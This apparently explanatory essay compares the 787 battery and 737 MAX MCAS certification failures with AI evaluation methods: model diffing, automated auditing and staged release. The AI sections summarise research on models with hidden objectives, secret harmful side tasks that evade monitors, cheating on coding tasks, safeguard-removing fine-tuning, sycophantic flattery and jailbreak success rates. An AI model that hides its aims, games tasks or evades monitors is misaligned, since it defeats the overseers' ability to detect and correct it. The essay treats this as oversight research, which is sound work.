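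The FAA issued nine special conditions in 2007. The first required battery cells to stay at safe temperatures and pressures during charging and discharging. The second required a design that ruled out "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". The FAA had recognised the hazard specific to this type of battery and written a requirement for it more than five years before the first battery failed in service.

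The weakness was in how Boeing showed it met the requirement. In November 2006 GS Yuasa, the battery's maker, drove a steel nail through one cell of a charged battery to short-circuit it internally. Smoke came out, but the neighbouring cells only warmed up. Boeing concluded from this test and the record of similar cells that an internal short circuit would not spread or start a fire.

A single test can't support that conclusion. By the earlier formula for runs without failures, one success gives an upper bound of 0.95 on the chance that the heat spreads.

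The test conditions were also too mild. GS Yuasa tested an early version of the battery at the temperature of a typical flight, about 10 to 15°C, although the battery was allowed to reach 70°C. The case was not electrically grounded, although it would be on the aircraft. When investigators later repeated the test, the heat spread in both of the Japanese tests with a grounded case, at 30°C and 70°C, but not in one with an ungrounded case at 30°C. In an American test with an ungrounded case at 70°C, it spread to every cell. In these few tests, either grounding or high temperature was enough for the heat to spread, and the original test had neither.

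In a review meant to deal with a new technology, Boeing used the same 70°C limit that applied to nickel-cadmium batteries on other aircraft. That limit suited the older technology, but investigators found that the 787's cells began to heat themselves at about 62°C.

### The predicted failure rate and the two failures

Boeing predicted that a battery cell on the 787 would vent, releasing gas or smoke, about once in 10 million flight hours. On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later another battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing in Takamatsu, Japan. The 787 fleet had by then flown less than 52,000 hours. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

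The prediction came from about 14,000 similar industrial cells, none of which had failed. That number of cells may have been adequate. A 787 battery has eight cells, so by the 3/t rule, supporting a rate of one failure in 10 million battery-hours requires about 240 million cell-hours without a failure. Fourteen thousand cells would accumulate that in about two years of continuous use.

GS Yuasa judged the two uses similar, but NTSB investigators found no documented analysis of how the cells' workloads and surroundings differed. For example, only the aircraft's cells would go through repeated changes in altitude.

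There had also been warnings. A test battery caught fire in 2006, and a cell vented during another test in 2009. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit both times. Engineers responded by improving the protection against faulty charging. This was sensible, but it didn't protect the other cells if one short-circuited for another reason.

Boeing's safety assessment treated overcharging as the only known way for a battery to catch fire. According to an NTSB letter, Boeing and FAA representatives testified at a 2013 hearing that they had considered the second special condition relevant only to failures that involved both smoke and fire. Because Boeing had already ruled out a fire from an internal short circuit, the FAA did not require a certification test for one.

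After the failures, Boeing added insulation between the cells and put each battery in a steel enclosure with a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft. The special conditions had not required the enclosure, which, like the Therac-20's interlocks, should work whatever the cause of a failure.

### The changed product rule and the 737 MAX

Many new airliners are updated versions of older ones. Under the changed product rule, each change to an approved design, and each area the change affects, must normally meet the latest regulations. Unaffected areas can still follow the older regulations, and so can some changed parts, for example if meeting the latest regulation would be impractical. If the changes are so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again, the maker must apply for a new type certificate, the approval for a design.

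The rule saves work on parts that have not changed. It may also help safety, since a maker that had to recertify a whole aircraft to improve one part might decide not to improve it.

The FAA approved the first 737 MAX in 2017 as a new version of an aircraft certified in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS to keep its handling consistent with earlier 737s, according to FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how the original version worked:

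1. A sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.
2. If the angle was too high while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels.
4. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

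The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. On 29 October 2018 the left sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar sequence, killing 157.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

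Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake and rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four grades. In choosing this rating, Boeing assumed, as it did for all its models, that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately adjust the stabiliser to relieve any heavy force on the controls, and would follow a memorised procedure if the problem continued.

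The FAA asked an international team of aviation experts, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), to examine how it had certified the flight controls. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains that designers expected pilots to respond within four seconds, taking one second to notice the failure and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move it about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing expected pilots could overcome. On the accident flights, the first movement lasted nine or ten seconds, enough to move the stabiliser about 2.5 degrees.

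The four-second figure came from guidance for test pilots, who know which failure to expect. JATR members found no studies to support it and traced the three-second reaction time to guidance from 1968. An airline pilot on an ordinary flight may take much longer to react.

Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots did not get the other warnings it would have caused. On the accident flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Those crews faced several problems at once, while the pilots in the simulator had to respond to only one fairly clear problem.

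The assumptions had some basis. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. MCAS activated several times before that crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, and they then finished the flight. Their success shows that pilots could regain control, but not that they would respond immediately.

### Why assessing changes one by one was not enough

JATR members found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. Boeing showed that each change, and the areas it affected, met the relevant regulations. The rule had worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover their combined effects.

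The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them, so the rule did not require anyone to assess them again. But MCAS used their readings, and a false reading that had been less dangerous on the older aircraft could now make the new one dive. Checking what a change affects will not reveal this kind of problem, so the review recommended that makers also identify "areas affecting a change".

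This would add a lot of work. If an update makes ten changes to an aircraft with 200 unchanged systems, there are 2,000 pairs to consider, and most will be harmless. The review recommended an even broader approach: the maker should assume that a change affects the whole aircraft until it can show otherwise. Makers could limit the work by spending more effort on changes with larger effects, such as software that can move a control surface by itself.

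MCAS also changed during certification. Boeing first designed it for high speeds and extended it to low speeds in March 2016. Boeing reassessed the hazard in a simulator and kept the same rating. But the review found that the safety documents did not consistently reflect the change, and that separate groups at the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments. A specialist who read only one document could have underestimated what the software did.

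### What has changed in the rules

Revision of the changed product rule has been slow. According to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026), the FAA set up an advisory committee in April 2024. It asked the committee to propose, among other things, objective criteria for when a changed aircraft needs a new certificate, and guidance on assessing changes across the whole aircraft. The committee submitted 14 recommendations, which do not bind the FAA. In March 2026, seven years after the second crash, the FAA extended the committee's work to 15 July so it could complete further tasks.

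In June 2026 the FAA also proposed to reduce the need for special conditions by writing some of them into its regulations, which it expects would reduce costs without reducing safety. Most of the examples in NATA's *FAA Proposes Updates to Transport Airplane Certification Standards* (2026), a notice from an aviation trade association, concern cabin layouts, evacuation and signs. It makes sense to stop treating a feature as novel once the FAA has approved it many times, but the new regulation then becomes an inherited requirement, and someone will eventually have to check whether it still fits.

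The NTSB recommended testing lithium-ion batteries by forcing one cell into thermal runaway with the battery installed as it would be on the aircraft. The FAA replied in 2014 that it was working on a revised industry standard that included a single-cell test. The NTSB welcomed this but worried that a standard for the battery alone might not cover how makers install it.

### Recording which version the evidence describes

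NTSB investigators also found that Boeing's documents did not link each special condition to the assumptions, requirements and tests that supported it. They thought this had probably contributed to the omission of a thermal runaway test. A safety case can record these links, and software can then help identify which evidence is out of date after a change.

Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, propose attaching to each piece of evidence a list of every document or component that engineers used to produce it, with the version they used. If the current version of any listed item is later than the one used, the software marks the evidence for review.

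Their example is a system that warns truck drivers when fuel is low, because a truck that runs out of fuel can lose its powered steering and brakes. The software design has five tasks that share one processor. Engineers have used a model checker, a program that explores a system's possible states, to show that the tasks cannot block one another.

Suppose the engineers later move fuel estimation into the task that displays the warning, and delete the original task. They update the part of the safety case that describes what the tasks do, but forget to update the analysis of whether the tasks can block one another. The software marks the analysis as out of date because the design is now version 1.1 and the analysis still lists an older version as its input. It also marks as out of date a claim about the design of the old fuel-estimating task.

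The method can also follow indirect links. If a durability test supports an FMEA, and the FMEA supports a fault tree, a change to the tested part should lead someone to review all three. Jaradat and Graydon had not implemented the idea or tested how much it helps.

Changes are harder to review in a product family, because a device with 20 optional features can have up to 2²⁰ versions, or about a million. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that analyses the safety arguments for a whole family at once and identifies which parts a change may have made out of date. The paper demonstrates the tool on a family of medical devices. The tool's results for each product must match those from analysing that product separately, which makes it more trustworthy than a quick manual comparison.

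### What version tracking cannot see

Version tracking would have helped with the 787. Engineers redesigned the battery twice after the nail test of November 2006, so tracking would have flagged the test to be repeated. But repeating it with the new battery again ungrounded and cool might have given the same reassuring result.

When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds on the 737 MAX, a tracking tool could have flagged the older hazard documents. It would not have flagged the evidence about the angle-of-attack sensors, because the sensors' version had not changed. Engineers could have found the problem with that evidence only by recording what the sensors' safety depended on, including which systems used their readings.

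A tool also cannot mark evidence as out of date if nobody has collected it. If the safety case for a battery bus has no claim about battery fires, there is no document to mark. The tool also misses changes in the surroundings unless someone records them as inputs. Ariane 5's trajectory was missing from the guidance unit's specification, so it would probably have had no version number to compare.

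Reviewing changes can also produce too many warnings. An AI developer could list a model's weights, instructions, tools and safeguards as inputs to each evaluation. Giving a chatbot new tools would then mark its chat evaluations for review. But retraining changes the weights, so it would mark every evaluation for review. A developer that retrains monthly would have to rerun every evaluation each month or decide which warnings to ignore.

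### Comparing two versions of an AI model

Version numbers show that a model has changed, but not how. Researchers use "model diffing" to look for the differences. The simplest method is to give both versions the same prompts and compare their answers, but this can miss rare behaviour. If the new version gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 prompts, a developer who tries 1,000 has about a 10% chance of seeing it.

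Aranguri and McGrath (2025), in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, describe a way to make such behaviour more common during a test. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a score, and a higher score makes that text more likely. The method exaggerates the difference between the two versions' scores:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

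Suppose, as a simplification, that an answer depends on a single choice, and that training has raised the chance of a dangerous answer from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, a hundredfold increase. With α = 1, the method multiplies the odds by another hundred, to about 1 in 100. The developer would then probably see the answer within a few hundred prompts. Exaggeration can also produce answers that the real model would almost never give, so the developer has to check each finding against the real model.

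Other methods compare the internal activity of two models. A crosscoder is a small network trained to describe the activity of both models with one shared list of features, which are patterns that often correspond to recognisable topics or behaviours. A feature that matters in only one model may indicate something that training added or removed. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared a base model with its chat version and found that the usual training method for crosscoders could make features look new when the base model already had them. A different training method reduced these false differences and revealed features related to refusing requests and recognising false information.

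These studies show that the methods can find real differences, but not how often a developer would find a dangerous change in an ordinary update, or how many harmless differences the developer would have to investigate first.

Model diffing also misses faults that both versions share, as the changed product rule does. If a developer gives an unchanged model new tools, there is no change in the weights to study, although an old fault may now do much more harm.

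### Automated auditing

In automated auditing, one AI model investigates another. The auditing model can invent situations and can sometimes examine the other model's training data or internal activity. Unlike a fixed benchmark, it can also ask follow-up questions, for example about an odd answer.

Researchers test auditors on models with known faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed automated graders favoured, and to hide this aim. Three of four human teams found the aim. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

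In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, also from 2025, Anthropic researchers gave the same problem to an AI auditor. It found the hidden aim in 13% of investigations, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. If ten investigations each had an independent 13% chance, at least one would be right about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones. The model always had a hidden aim, so these rates do not show how often the auditor would report a hidden aim in a model that had none.

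A larger test set, *AuditBench* (2026), has 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help an AI auditor much, because the auditor used them badly or misread the results. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the set does not measure false positives either.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured both missed attacks and false alarms in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. Their auditing agent looked for customers who fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards. It could examine the training data and compare the model before and after fine-tuning. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 56.2% of the attacks.

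If attacks are rare, most alarms will still be false, as with the disease-detecting model described earlier. If 100 of 100,000 fine-tuned models are attacks, the auditor would catch about 56 and wrongly flag about 999 of the others, so only about 5% of its alarms would be correct. The measured 1% false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The researchers ran more than 1,400 audits but used only five harmless fine-tuned models, and auditing the same five repeatedly does little to show how often the auditor would wrongly flag others. The researchers also found it hard to detect harmless-looking fine-tuning that had accidentally weakened a model's safety, which is closer to what could go wrong in an ordinary update.

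### Staged release with monitoring

A developer using staged release widens access only if monitoring current users gives acceptable results, much as airlines lengthen overhaul intervals in age exploration.

The size of each stage determines what it can reveal. If a failure occurs in a share r of tasks and the monitor detects a share d of failures, the chance of at least one detection in n independent tasks is:

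1 − (1 − rd)ⁿ

Suppose a model fails dangerously in 1 of 10,000 tasks and the monitor detects half of these failures. If 100 employees each give the model ten tasks a day for 20 working days, the monitor has about a 63% chance of detecting at least one failure. If the model is then released and users give it a million tasks a day, the developer should expect about 100 dangerous failures on the first day.

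The first users may also differ from later ones. Employees of an AI company may rarely ask a chatbot for personal advice, so their use might not reveal the kind of harm GPT-4o's flattery caused. A better plan would add different kinds of users at each stage and specify in advance which results would stop the release.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested filters that block requests and answers about dangerous subjects such as chemical weapons. The filters reduced the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. The researchers had specified in advance what the filters should block, so the result does not show how the filters would handle an unexpected hazard.

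In *SHADE-Arena* (2025), Kutasov, Sun and colleagues tested monitors on agents that had been given an ordinary job and a secret harmful one. Given one harmful run and one honest run, the best monitor would rate the harmful one as more suspicious about 87% of the time. That is useful for choosing which runs a person should read, but too unreliable for blocking actions automatically when nearly all runs are honest.

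Reading a model's reasoning can help a monitor detect misbehavior. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a monitor detected 95% of a model's systematic cheating on coding tasks when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. But in the hacking incident described earlier, Anthropic's monitor did worse with the reasoning, because it accepted the model's false belief that nothing was real. Running one monitor with the reasoning and another without it would reduce the risk of both making that mistake.

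These studies evaluate monitors, not staged release as a whole. OpenAI's account of its long-running model doesn't report how often a limited release reveals a serious failure before wide release, or how often it leads to an unnecessary pause.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | When it acts | What people need beforehand | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special conditions | Before approval | Recognition that a feature is new, and some idea of how it fails | Hazards missing from the general regulations | Faults that weak tests of the new requirement do not reveal |
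| Changed product rule | When a maker changes an approved aircraft | A list of changes and what they affect | Changed areas that do not meet current regulations | Unchanged parts that make a change dangerous |
| Version tracking | After a recorded change | A list of what each piece of evidence depends on | Evidence about an older version | Unrecorded changes and hazards with no evidence |
| Model diffing | After further training | Both versions and suitable prompts | New or more common behaviour | Faults that both versions share |
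| Automated auditing | Usually before release | A broad idea of what counts as harmful | Behaviour that fixed tests do not cover | Well-hidden behaviour, or harm the auditor does not recognise |
| Staged release with monitoring | During early use | Ways to recognise harm and withdraw the system | Failures that depend on real users and surroundings | Rare failures, and harm that later users would suffer |

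A developer can sometimes combine these methods with little effort. The developer can use version tracking to identify which evaluations need repeating, and model diffing to find new questions to include in them. An auditor can then investigate any suspicious answers. If a failure appears only after release, the developer can add it to the incident-derived evaluations for the next version.

Staged release requires the least advance knowledge of a hazard, but it is suitable only if the first failures are likely to be minor and the developer can stop the system quickly. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day. An airline that relied on early flights to reveal a fault like the one in MCAS could lose an aircraft before discovering it.
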